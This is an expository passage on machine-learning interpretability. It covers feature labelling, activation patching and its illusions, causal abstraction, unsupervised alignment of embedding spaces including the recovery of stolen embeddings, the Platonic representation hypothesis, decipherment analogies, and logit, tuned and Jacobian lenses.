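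In *Network model of shape-from-shading*, Lehky and Sejnowski (1988) found that their network's units responded to images much as neurons in the visual cortex do. Anyone who recorded from the units one at a time would probably have called them edge or bar detectors. But the units were there because they helped the network do its task, which was to compute curvature.

We can't tell from the responses of neurons in the cortex alone whether they detect edges, measure curvature or do both. Lehky and Sejnowski recommended also studying a neuron's *projective field*, its connections to neurons at later stages of processing. The connections from InceptionV1's curve detectors to its circle and spiral detectors are evidence of this kind.

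Lehky and Sejnowski had an advantage over people who study language models, because they had chosen their network's task and knew what its output meant. A feature in the middle of a language model may contribute to thousands of tasks that nobody has listed.

### Labels based on the output

The easiest effect of a feature to find is which words it promotes. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) uses these words to label features in two ways. One method multiplies the feature's direction by the unembedding and gives a language model the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. The other strengthens the feature on 32 short pieces of random text and lists the tokens whose scores change most. Both take far less computation than searching a large corpus for activating examples.

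They compared these labels with labels from activating examples on two tests:

- **Input.** A language model reads the label and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The label passes if the feature is more active, on average, on the first five.
- **Output.** The researchers steer the model with the feature and, separately, with two random features. A judge passes the label by picking the right one of the three sets of text, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

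Labels did better on the test that matched their source, whether a feature's inputs or its outputs. For autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, labels from activating examples passed the output test 49.2% of the time, compared with 56.5% for labels from the unembedding and 54.9% for labels from strengthening the feature. For neurons in a version of Llama 3.1 8B, labels from activating examples passed the input test 85.6% of the time, compared with 71.2% and 74% for the other two. Labels that drew on all three sources usually did best on both tests. Still, a label that fails the output test more than 40% of the time is a poor guide to steering, although Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that this test is fairly noisy.

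Combining the two kinds of evidence can also reveal a meaning that neither shows alone. One feature was active on sentences about competition in business and finance, and strengthening it made the model write about war. The researchers concluded that it promotes the idea of war in business and social settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". The label "British writer" for feature 2117 similarly depended on both the passages about tea and the spelling "colour".

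To see how often the two sides differ, the researchers read the labels of 100 Gemma features that had passed both tests:

| Relation between the two labels | Share of features |
|---|---|
| Much the same | 41% |
| The output label is more general | 23% |
| Each adds something to the other | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

The sample leaves out features whose labels failed a test, so unrelated labels may be more common among features in general.

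Output labels also help with features that seem never to be active. In some Gemma dictionaries, up to 29% of the features were inactive on every passage in the dataset, so there were no examples to label them from. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts using the words that such features promote or suppress. These prompts activated 62% of the features tested in the residual stream, but only 9.1% of those tested in MLP layers. Most of the successful prompts contained a single word piece after the start-of-text marker. Researchers can therefore use a model's weights to write text that fills some of the gaps in a dataset.

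These methods can only describe a feature in terms of the model's vocabulary. A feature that tracks a position in the text, for instance, may not promote any particular word.

### Labels based on the weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, go further and use neither text nor a language model to interpret features. Multiplying a feature's detecting weights and its direction by different parts of the language model gives four kinds of information:

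| Part of the feature | Multiplied by | What the result indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting weights | Embedding | Input tokens that tend to activate the feature |
| Direction | Unembedding | Output tokens that the feature promotes |
| Direction | Query weights of the next attention layer | How the feature changes what its position attends to |
| Direction | Key weights of the next attention layer | How the feature changes which positions attend to its own |

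The last two rows involve attention heads. A head computes a query at one position and a key at each position it could attend to, and it attends most to the position where the dot product of query and key is highest. A feature can therefore be important for directing attention without corresponding to any word.

Liu and Deng then counted the features that do have a word-level meaning. A feature passed their test if its top ten tokens had similar spellings and similar embeddings, and its scores were concentrated on a few tokens. One feature that passed promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "frozen" and "cold". Another promotes "ex", "EX" and "exc", which are spelled alike but have little meaning in common. Conversely, a feature for synonyms with unrelated spellings might fail.

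When Liu and Deng looked at the tokens that features promote, an average of 24% of features per layer in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in the larger Gemma 2 9B passed all three measures. These figures depend heavily on the cutoffs. Liu and Deng set the cutoff for each measure at its median in a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, so half of that layer's features pass each measure by definition. If the measures were independent, one eighth of the layer's features would pass all three, and if they always agreed, half would. The percentages therefore don't show what share of Gemma's features are meaningful.

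The differences between layers are more informative, since they stayed much the same when Liu and Deng moved the cutoffs. In Gemma, the share was high in early and late layers and lower in between. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, the two sides differed. Early features often detected coherent groups of words but almost never promoted them, while over half of the features in the last layer did promote them. Around layer 11, fewer than 1% of features passed on either side. Lists of words are therefore least useful in the middle of that model, where the model's input and output also help least in finding a label.

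Liu and Deng checked their predictions by ablation. For up to 100 features per layer that had passed the test, they ran the model on the text that most activated each feature, removed the feature, and measured the change in the score of its top token. They compared this change with the effect of removing a feature of similar size that was active at the same position but had failed the test. Removing the feature that had passed had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model.

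They also ablated features that they had identified from the weights, without using any text, as directing attention. Removing a feature that strongly affects a query changed the head's attention by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing a comparison feature. For keys, the ratio was 9 to 37. These effects are large, but each ablation used the text that most activated the feature, so the results may not hold for the weaker activations that are much more common.

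### Swapping Texas for California

Suppressing a feature shows whether it matters for an answer. Replacing it with another feature can show more, because the researcher can predict what the new answer should be. This resembles how linguists use minimal pairs such as "pat" and "bat".

In work published in 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied a model that answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced the model's features for Texas with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The word "Texas" appears in neither the question nor the answer, so this is good evidence that the model works out the state as an intermediate step.

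The swap shows that the model doesn't go straight from "Dallas" to "Austin" without using the Texas features. It is weaker evidence that the features swapped in mean "California", since features that only promoted "Sacramento" would have the same effect on this question. Asking about the state's largest city or its governor could distinguish the two, because the same swap should produce a Californian answer if the features mean "California".

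An interpretability researcher can change an activation into one that the model never produces by itself. The output may then change for a reason unrelated to how the model normally works. Linguists avoid this problem when they compare a minimal pair, because both words belong to the language.

### A patch along an unused route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen when researchers swap only part of an activation. To copy the amount of a direction v from activation a into activation b, they use

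b′ = b + (v · a − v · b)v

where v has length one. This leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 if a concept is present and −1 if it is absent, but later parts of the model don't use it. They use only the second number, which is always 0.

Now patch from (1, 0) into (−1, 0) along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2. The dot products are 1/√2 and −1/√2, so their difference is √2, and the patch adds √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1):

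| | First number (unread) | Second number (read) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation with the concept | 1 | 0 |
| Activation without the concept | −1 | 0 |
| The same activation after the patch | 0 | 1 |

The second number has changed from 0 to 1, so the output changes. This happens because the patch has carried information from the unread number into the read one, a route that the model never uses. The diagonal therefore appears to represent the concept even though it doesn't, since it differs between the two activations and patching it changes the answer.

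Makelov and colleagues also built a tiny network in which only the third of three internal numbers normally affects the output. For an input x, the internal activation is (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second number plus the third, which equals x. Patching the third number from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0) instead gives the activation (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1, which is also 5. The two patches can't be distinguished by their outputs, even though only the first changes the number that the network normally uses.

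The same thing happens in a real language model, GPT-2 Small. It completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the name that appears only once. Earlier research found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but contributes very little.

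Makelov and colleagues used optimisation to find the direction in that MLP that did most to reverse the answer when patched. They then found a similar direction in the residual stream. They measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of 100% removes the preference, and a larger one reverses it on average.

| What the researchers patched | In the MLP | In the residual stream |
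|---|---|---|
| The direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its unread part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP's output matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the MLP's activation have no effect on anything later. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, most of the effect disappeared. Patching the whole MLP activation made the model slightly more confident in the correct name. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks, so the optimisation method can find a direction that the model does use. But when the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, the method found a direction in the MLP with an even stronger effect, so it is doubtful that the original MLP direction reflected anything the MLP had learned.

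Much the same happens with facts. Patching a single direction in an MLP can make GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappears when the patch leaves out the part of the direction that the rest of the model doesn't read. Changing a fact by editing a layer is therefore poor evidence that the model stores the fact there.

### Controls for substitution

Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream rather than in an MLP, which information can bypass more easily. They also recommend checking a direction without relying on the final answer, for example by finding which components write to the direction and which read from it.

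Edits to autoencoder features need further care. If researchers change a feature and then replace the activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction, they also remove everything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a way to avoid this, which is to add only the change to the original activation x:

x′ = x + (new strength − old strength) × (the feature's direction)

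They also list edits that change nothing, equally large edits in other directions, replacement values that occur naturally, and measurements of unrelated outputs. Natural values bring an intervention closer to a minimal pair, but they aren't enough on their own. In the two-number example, the patch sets the diagonal to a value it has when the concept is present, but still produces the combination (0, 1), which never occurs.

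An ablation with no effect can also mislead. If a model has two routes to the same answer, removing either one may change nothing even though the model uses both. The question about grass alone couldn't rule out that the hex feature was contributing to the answer alongside a backup. The hex question was also valuable because the feature's effect on the code suggests that it has a different function.

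*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejects the word "illusion" for what Makelov and colleagues found. It argues that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition, and that the illusions they saw in practice came from how they trained and evaluated their method.

Makelov and colleagues themselves point out a difficulty. In the two-number example, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) both vary with the concept, and the number that the model reads is half the difference between them. So one could also say that the model represents the concept twice and that the two representations always cancel. Then the patch reveals a real representation by changing it without changing the other. Both descriptions fit all the activations, weights and intervention results.

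This resembles Quine's rival translations, and even complete access to the model doesn't show which description is correct. Makelov and colleagues prefer the simpler one. They argue that a similar direction should exist in any MLP that lies between two components that pass a feature from one to the other, and that it would be surprising if all of those MLPs contained meaningful representations that happened to cancel. Their argument is persuasive for GPT-2 Small, partly because the effect persisted with random weights. As they acknowledge, it assumes that components such as MLPs and attention heads are the right way to divide a model.

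### Mappings that fit any network

The patches above involve straight directions, but researchers can also look for more complicated correspondences between a network and an algorithm. In this approach, called *causal abstraction*, they propose an algorithm with named variables and learn a reversible mapping from the network's activations to those variables. They then change a variable through the mapping and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is the interchange accuracy.

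In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the mapping can be as complicated as we like, then under fairly weak assumptions any algorithm that solves a task fits any network that solves it. Passing this test therefore doesn't show which algorithm the network uses. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, that for each possible output every layer has some activation that leads to it, and that the network has enough room for the algorithm's variables.

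To see why, suppose the proposed variable is "the repeated name came first". Because every input has its own activation, an unrestricted mapping can identify the exact input and compute the variable itself. When a researcher then changes the variable, the mapping has to return an activation from which the network can continue. It can return one that leads to the answer the algorithm requires, since the assumptions guarantee that one exists. The match with the algorithm therefore comes from the mapping, much as a powerful enough probe could compute an Othello board from the moves.

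Experiments show that such mappings can be learned in practice, even for networks that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues used the repeated-name problem with Pythia language models of 31 million to 410 million weights, the two smallest of which never learn the task. With a flexible nonlinear mapping, the researchers got perfect interchange accuracy on models of every size while their weights were still random.

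Decipherers also face this danger. Georgiev interpreted Linear B so loosely that he could find a reading for any tablet, whereas Ventris had fixed his spelling rules before he saw the tripod tablet.

Researchers usually limit a mapping by making it linear. Linear mappings approached perfect accuracy only on the fully trained 410-million-weight model, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own ability. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but can't formally justify restricting mappings to linear ones, since a network need not encode information linearly. Linear mappings also sometimes did better than the model itself, so they too may add some information.

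Testing on new examples is another check. When Sutter and colleagues trained the flexible mapping on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low, as one would expect if it had partly memorised the names. A mapping that works on unseen names is therefore much better evidence than one that works only on its training names. But Makelov and colleagues tested their direction in the MLP on new names, objects and sentence patterns, and it still changed the model's preference by 46.7%. Testing on new examples can expose memorisation, but finding an unused route requires looking at what the model reads.

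## Matching the representations of two models without a dictionary

Causal abstraction maps a network onto an algorithm, but researchers can also map one network onto another. If they know what the second network's representations mean, they can use the mapping to label those of the first. They usually fit the mapping to pairs, such as the two networks' activations on the same sentences. Sometimes they can match the two sets of vectors without pairs, using only the shape of each set, much as a decipherer with no bilingual text would like to do.

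### Rotating English onto Spanish

The method began with word embeddings. Training places words near each other if they occur in similar contexts, and it depends only on the dot products between vectors. Rotating all the vectors together leaves the dot products unchanged, so the random starting weights determine which way the vector for "milk" points, but not how far it is from "cheese". Spanish writers use *leche* and *queso* in similar contexts too, so the Spanish vectors should form much the same arrangement at a different angle. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues used this similarity and a small dictionary to learn a linear map from one language's vectors to another's.

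If the map has to be a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, a formula gives the best one. Let x be the vector of an English word in the dictionary and y the vector of its Spanish translation. We want the W that minimises the sum of ‖Wx − y‖² over all the pairs. Since a rotation doesn't change lengths,

‖Wx − y‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2(y · Wx)

and only the last term depends on W. So we need to make the sum of y · Wx as large as possible. For each pair, we multiply every entry of y by every entry of x to get a matrix yxᵀ. We then add up these matrices and factor the total:

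M = Σ yxᵀ = USVᵀ

Here U and V are rotations or reflections, and S only stretches space along its axes. The best W is UVᵀ, which is M without the stretching. This is the *orthogonal Procrustes* solution.

Here is a dictionary of two words, with vectors in two dimensions:

| Pair | English vector x | Spanish vector y |
|---|---|---|
| milk, *leche* | (2, 0) | (0, 3) |
| bread, *pan* | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |

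M has the rows (0, −1) and (6, 0). It factors into a stretch by 6 along the first axis and then a quarter turn anticlockwise, so W is the quarter turn. W sends "bread" exactly to *pan* and "milk" to (0, 2), which has the right direction but the wrong length. W also translates words outside the dictionary. If "cheese" is (2, 1), W sends it to (−1, 2), and we would look for *queso* near that point.

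### Removing the dictionary

Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, found the rotation without any known word pairs. They trained a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish rotated English vectors from real Spanish ones, and adjusted the rotation until the discriminator did badly. This roughly aligned the two sets of vectors. They then picked out common words that were each other's nearest neighbours, treated these pairs as a dictionary, and applied the Procrustes formula. For English and Spanish, the resulting map translated roughly 80% of words correctly, about as many as a map learned from a real dictionary.

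Matching representations without a dictionary works only if the cloud of vectors is asymmetrical, because a symmetrical cloud, such as a ring of weekdays, would fit the other model's equally well in several positions.

The method also requires the two clouds to have the same shape. Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, found that it translated almost no words correctly between English and Finnish or Estonian, which have much richer systems of word endings. It also failed when the two languages' texts came from different fields, such as parliamentary debates and medical documents. Results were much better when words spelled the same in both languages served as a makeshift dictionary. A decipherer would often have both problems. For instance, the Linear B tablets are palace records, while the earliest Greek texts that scholars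 could already read are mostly poetry.

### Translating a stolen database

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) moved from matching words to matching whole passages. Many companies store documents as embeddings, with one vector per passage and similar vectors for similar passages. Jha and colleagues asked whether a thief who stole these vectors, but had neither the documents nor the model that produced them, could translate the vectors into those of another model that anyone can run.

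This is harder than translating words. Most English words have a Spanish counterpart somewhere in the vocabulary, but the thief's own collection of passages need not contain any of the stolen ones. The researchers' method, vec2vec, therefore learns to produce the vector that the second model would have given to the missing passage. It uses small neural networks to send vectors from both models into a shared space and out again to either model. Training minimises four penalties:

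| Penalty | What it discourages |
|---|---|
| Adversarial | Vectors that a discriminator can tell from real ones, both in the shared space and after translation |
| Reconstruction | Any change in a vector that enters the shared space and returns to its own model |
| Cycle consistency | Any change in a vector after translation to the other model and back |
| Vector space preservation | Dot products between translated vectors that don't fit the target space |

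The first three penalties are not enough on their own. A translator that swapped every passage about cricket with one about tax could fool the discriminator, and translating back would reverse the swap. The fourth penalty can catch this error because passages about cricket should stay close to those about football. When Jha and colleagues removed either the fourth penalty or cycle consistency from one translator, its accuracy fell from 91% to zero.

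They trained each translator on a million passages per model, with no passage in both sets. They then tested how often a translated vector was closer to the correct vector than to any of the other 8,191 candidates. Across 20 translations among five text models, this happened 82% to 100% of the time. Six of the translations were easy because they were between models built on BERT, whose vectors already matched almost perfectly. In the other 14, untranslated vectors did no better than chance.

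On medical records, accuracy in those 14 cases dropped to between 1% and 60%. Translation into the space of CLIP, which learned from images as well as text, succeeded at most 35% of the time. The method also needs a lot of data. One translator was 81% accurate with 50,000 vectors from the first model, but only 1% accurate with 10,000. Training was also unstable, so the researchers ran it from several starting points and kept the best result.

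Jha and colleagues also tested whether the thief could learn what the documents are about, by comparing each translated vector with the second model's vectors for a list of topics. For tweets, the closest topic was correct 24% to 38% of the time, about as often as with the second model's own vectors for the tweets. For medical records, the ten closest diagnoses included a correct one 9% to 36% of the time when the two models had different foundations, compared with at least 76% for a model's own vectors.

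### Landmarks instead of a discriminator

*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) does better with a much simpler method. It drops the discriminator and searches for a map that is close to a rotation. It first groups each model's vectors into 20 clusters, which act as landmarks. It then works out which landmarks correspond by comparing the similarities between landmarks within each model.

Suppose there are only three clusters in each model, with these similarities:

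| First model | Second model |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2: 0.6 | A and B: 0.3 |
| 1 and 3: 0.1 | A and C: 0.6 |
| 2 and 3: 0.3 | B and C: 0.1 |

Cluster 2 has similarities of 0.6 and 0.3 to the others, as does A, so they must correspond. Cluster 1 must then correspond to C, and 3 to B. If all three similarities were equal, nothing would distinguish the six possible matchings. With 20 clusters there are over two quintillion matchings, so the program searches for a good one without trying them all. It repeats the clustering and matching 30 times, because any single attempt may go wrong.

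The program then describes each vector by its similarity to every landmark and pairs it with the average of the 50 vectors in the other model whose descriptions are closest. The Procrustes formula computes a rotation from these rough pairs, the program uses the rotation to find better pairs, and the two steps repeat. Dar tested the method on the same 20 translations and got accuracies of 96% to 100%, although one pair of models needed 30 clusters. Each run used about 52,000 passages and took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, compared with one to seven days on a graphics processor for vec2vec. That a rotation works so well suggests that the vectors of these text models differ mainly in orientation, as English and Spanish word vectors do.

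### Images and captions

The five text models learned from similar material, so matching models trained on different kinds of data is a harder test. In *Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) matched vision models to language models without giving their program the correct pairs of pictures and captions. Their method, GeoWarP, also starts by matching clusters, but uses a better search. It then alternates between pairing pictures with captions and recomputing the rotation.

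They measured the average share of candidates that ranked ahead of the correct match, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance:

| Method | Text to text | Images to captions |
|---|---|---|
| vec2vec | 0.409 | near chance |
| mini-vec2vec | 0.0003 | 0.223 |
| GeoWarP | 0.0000 | 0.154 |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million pairs | | 0.0006 |

The result for vec2vec on text is far worse than Jha and colleagues' accuracies suggest. Schnaus and colleagues averaged over runs instead of choosing the best one, which may explain part of the difference. A thief without any pairs would struggle to tell which run was best.

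For images and captions, a score of 0.154 means that about 150 of every 1,000 captions ranked ahead of the right one. The program usually finds the right sort of scene but not the exact match. After matching, the vision models could still sort photographs into ten categories by comparing them with the category names. They were right 47.4% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing. The matching also worked when the pictures and captions came from different collections, though with a worse average score of 0.236, so the program was not just recovering a hidden one-to-one pairing.

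A few known pairs help a lot. With up to 20 pairs, GeoWarP's score was 14 to 28 times better than the best rival method's. The rivals needed at least 100 pairs to match GeoWarP's score with none, and one never matched it.

The method works best when the two models' spaces have similar shapes. But the usual measures of similarity require paired data, and Schnaus and colleagues say there is no reliable way to tell from unpaired data whether two spaces are similar enough. The method produces a rotation whether or not they are, so someone with no pairs might not know whether to trust the result.

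### Whether models are converging

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Minyoung Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed that these similarities arise because pictures and sentences are products of the same world. Models that get better at handling either should therefore converge on the same statistical representation of that world. They compared vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, and found that more capable language models had representations more similar to those of the vision models.

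They used two kinds of measure. The local one, *mutual nearest neighbours*, finds the ten images closest to a given image in the vision model and the ten captions closest to its caption in the language model, then counts how many of those captions belong to those images. The global one, *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of images with those between all pairs of captions.

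Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that model size inflates such scores. The CKA score between two unrelated sets of n vectors with d dimensions grows with d/n, and d was up to eight times n in this comparison. Chance overlap between neighbours doesn't depend on d and is only about 1% here. Depth also inflates the scores, because Huh and colleagues reported the best score over all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs.

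To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times and recomputed the best score each time. They took the score τ that only 5% of the shuffles exceeded and rescaled the real score s:

calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.14. They then checked how closely the scores still tracked the language models' ability, across 204 pairs of models:

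| Measure | Correlation with ability, raw | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| CKA (global) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (global) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours (local) | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging on which things are neighbours, but not on the overall arrangement or even the distances between neighbours. The correlations of 0.45 and 0.39 are still compatible with a weaker global trend.

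You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that this comparison changes two things at once. Mutual nearest neighbours is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. They therefore built a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each model, they found the shortest network of links that connects all 1,024 examples, and they counted the links that two models shared. After the same calibration, this overlap also rose with ability, and its correlation with the local measure was 0.968.

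Next, You et al. gave less credit to shared links whose lengths differed. The scores kept about 85% of their value under a mild version of this rule and less than 6% under a strict version. Some drop was inevitable because the rule can only lower a score, but the trend with ability also flattened. They conclude that models converge on which things are related, at both scales, and much less on how far apart they are. However, their global measure is partly local, because the shortest network always includes the link from each point to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the network. This may account for some of the very high correlation.

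Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 language models with one another by correlating the rank order of distances between sentences. The correlation was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences, but only about 0.10 over the closest pairs. This seems to be the opposite of what Gröger and colleagues found, but both findings can be true because the two studies asked different questions. Wu and Khosla asked at which scale models agree more, while Gröger and colleagues asked at which scale agreement grows as models improve. Models could agree well about broad topics from early on and only slowly come to agree about finer distinctions.

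Even the trend in neighbours depends on the data. Koepke and colleagues reported in 2026 that it does not extend to newer language models on the Wikipedia captions, which are short and noisy. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues tested 21 language models in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026). The correlation between a model's ability and its similarity to a vision model was 0.46 on those captions, but 0.66 on detailed descriptions written by people. Shortening the descriptions to a tenth of their length lowered the correlation only to 0.59, so how clean the captions are seems to matter more than how long they are. With good captions, the best pairs of separately trained vision and language models shared over 30% of their neighbours. That is more than CLIP's image and text vectors share, but well below the roughly 50% shared by two models of the same kind.

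A matching program needs only enough shared structure between the two models it is given, even if they haven't converged. A rotation preserves every distance, so if vision and language models represent the same things as related but place them at different distances, no rotation can match the models exactly. This is consistent with the rough matches that Schnaus and colleagues found. It also leaves open whether the shared structure comes from the world or from similar training data and methods.

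### Why a complex language can be easier

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, worked out when translation is possible in principle without paired examples. Their motivating example was sperm whale calls, for which no translations exist. Their method considers a family of possible translators and chooses the one whose output is most plausible under a model of likely translations.

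They illustrate it with sentences about which animals eat which:

| English | Welsh |
|---|---|
| sharks eat sharks | bwytaodd siarc siarc |
| sharks eat salmon | bwytaodd siarc eog |
| salmon eat herring | bwytaodd eog bennog |
| herring eat mysidacea | |

*Bwytaodd* is in every Welsh sentence, so it must be the verb. Only sharks eat their own kind, so *siarc* is "shark", *eog* is "salmon" and *bennog* is "herring". Without the sentence about sharks eating sharks, the Welsh would describe a simple chain in which one animal eats a second, which eats a third. That chain would fit sharks, salmon and herring, but it would fit salmon, herring and mysidacea (small crustaceans) just as well. The extra fact makes the language more complex and leaves only one translation.

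Goldwasser and colleagues prove a general version of this for random networks of facts. With high probability, the share of mistranslated sentences is at most a constant times

log n / (α²d) + (1/α) √(r log n / m)

where n is the number of things the known language can mention, r is the number in the unknown language, d is the average number of facts about each thing, m is the number of sentences available, and α measures how far the two languages' facts agree, from 0 to 1. More text shrinks the second term but not the first. To shrink the first, we need more agreement or more facts about each thing, because a thing with many connections is harder to mistake for another. If α halves, four times as many facts per thing make up for it.

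The theory also requires the family of translators to be small, because an unrestricted translator could turn any text into plausible English, just as an unrestricted mapping can make any network fit an algorithm. In a second model, which assumes nothing about the structure of the unknown language, the error grows with the number of bits needed to specify a translator. The theorem is about sentences rather than vectors, but it gives a reason to prefer rotations and fits Dar's success with so little data.

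These results concern random facts, not real languages. They assume that the family contains a correct translator, and they show that enough information exists to find it, but not that a computer could do so in a reasonable time. Goldwasser and colleagues also raise the possibility that two beings could talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural, in which case plausible output alone would not reveal the mistake.

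### A known language and a related one

Decipherers need a known language related to the one they are deciphering. *Neural Decipherment via Minimum-Cost Flow* (Luo, Cao and Barzilay, 2019) describes a program that matches Linear B words to Greek ones. There is too little Linear B text to train good word vectors, so the program compares spellings instead. It works out which signs correspond to which Greek letters while pairing up the words. It assumes that related words keep their sounds in the same order and that most words have a single counterpart.

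The program paired 84.7% of 919 Linear B words correctly when each had a Greek counterpart on the list. When the list had only 455 Greek names, so that about half the Linear B words had no counterpart, it got 67.3% of the possible pairs right. On Ugaritic, an ancient relative of Hebrew, it scored 65.9%, but it got nothing right without the assumption about the order of sounds. That assumption makes sense only for related languages, and Luo and colleagues supplied Greek as the language to match with Linear B, a connection Ventris had to discover for himself.

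For language models, a related language is easy to find, because nearly all of them learn from human text. Researchers who can run both models can give them the same sentences and collect as many pairs of vectors as they like. Matching without pairs is therefore useful mainly when someone has only the vectors, and as a test of how much meaning the vectors' arrangement carries.

It is harder to find a second model whose representations we can already interpret. The thief can read the stolen database because anyone can enter a word such as "invoice" or "asthma" into the second model and see which vector it produces. If nobody could interpret the second model either, even a perfect translation would only turn one set of unreadable vectors into another.

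A match can show that feature 2117 in the middle layers of one model corresponds to some feature in the middle layers of another. A researcher who has labelled the first feature can then reuse the label for the second, but if the label is wrong, reusing it copies the mistake to the second model.

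## Reading the words a model is disposed to say

Researchers can sometimes label a language model's representations without using a second model. The unembedding has a row for every token in the vocabulary, so these tokens can serve as labels for directions in the last layer. If researchers can work out which directions in a middle layer lead to which directions in the last one, they can use the same labels to read the middle layer in words.

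### The logit lens

The simplest approach is to assume that both layers use the same directions. The *logit lens*, a method from 2020, multiplies a middle-layer activation h by the unembedding U, as if the remaining layers didn't exist:

scores = U h

"Logit" is another word for a token's score. The logit lens is a reasonable first guess, since each layer only adds to the residual stream. It works well near the output but often produces nonsense in early layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that for some models, such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo, the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions. It also warned that the same feature may have different directions in different layers.

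Suppose activations consist of two numbers, and the unembedding's rows are (1, 0) for "tea" and (0, 1) for "pot". Suppose also that the middle layers represent tea along (0, 1) and later layers move it to (1, 0). The middle-layer activation (0, 3) then represents tea, but the logit lens gives "tea" a score of 0 and "pot" a score of 3.

The tuned lens is meant to correct this with a linear map and a constant offset for each layer, trained to match the model's final output. It predicts that output well, which makes it less useful for seeing the steps that led there. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) tested it on a question that required the intermediate step "Mars" to reach the answer "red". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from about 38% of the way through the model and never ranked "Mars" first.

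### The Jacobian lens

The same researchers, who work at Anthropic, introduced an alternative in July 2026. They don't train a map to predict the output. Instead, they measure what a small change in an activation does to the output. If they change the activation at position t by a small amount d, the final activation at position t′ changes by roughly

(∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)) d

The part in brackets is a matrix called a Jacobian. Each entry gives the rate at which one number in the final activation changes as one number in the middle-layer activation changes. Position t′ can be t itself or any later position, because attention carries information forward. The researchers average this matrix over positions and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, then apply the unembedding:

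J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for t′ ≥ t

scores = U J h

This is the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens. The logit lens is the special case where J leaves every vector unchanged. Both lenses include a rescaling step that the formulas leave out. In the two-number example, J has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), so it turns (0, 3) into (3, 0), and "tea" correctly gets the score of 3.

A Jacobian from a single prompt would mix up what a direction stands for with how the model is using it in that prompt. Suppose a small push along some direction raises the score of "tea" by 1 in half of all contexts, because the model may mention tea sooner or later. The same push raises the score of "brown" by 3 when someone has just asked what colour a drink is, so a Jacobian from that context alone would suggest that the direction means "brown". If only one context in a hundred contains such a question, the average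 effect is 0.5 for "tea" and 0.03 for "brown", so the average mostly reflects a general disposition to say "tea".

The average Jacobian J also gives the best direction for steering. If u is a token's row in the unembedding, a small push d changes the token's score on average by u · (J d), which equals v · d, where v = Jᵀu. Among pushes of the same length, v · d is largest when d points along v. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) points out that v is therefore the direction that raises the score fastest on average across contexts. Every token in the vocabulary has its own v, called its J-lens vector.

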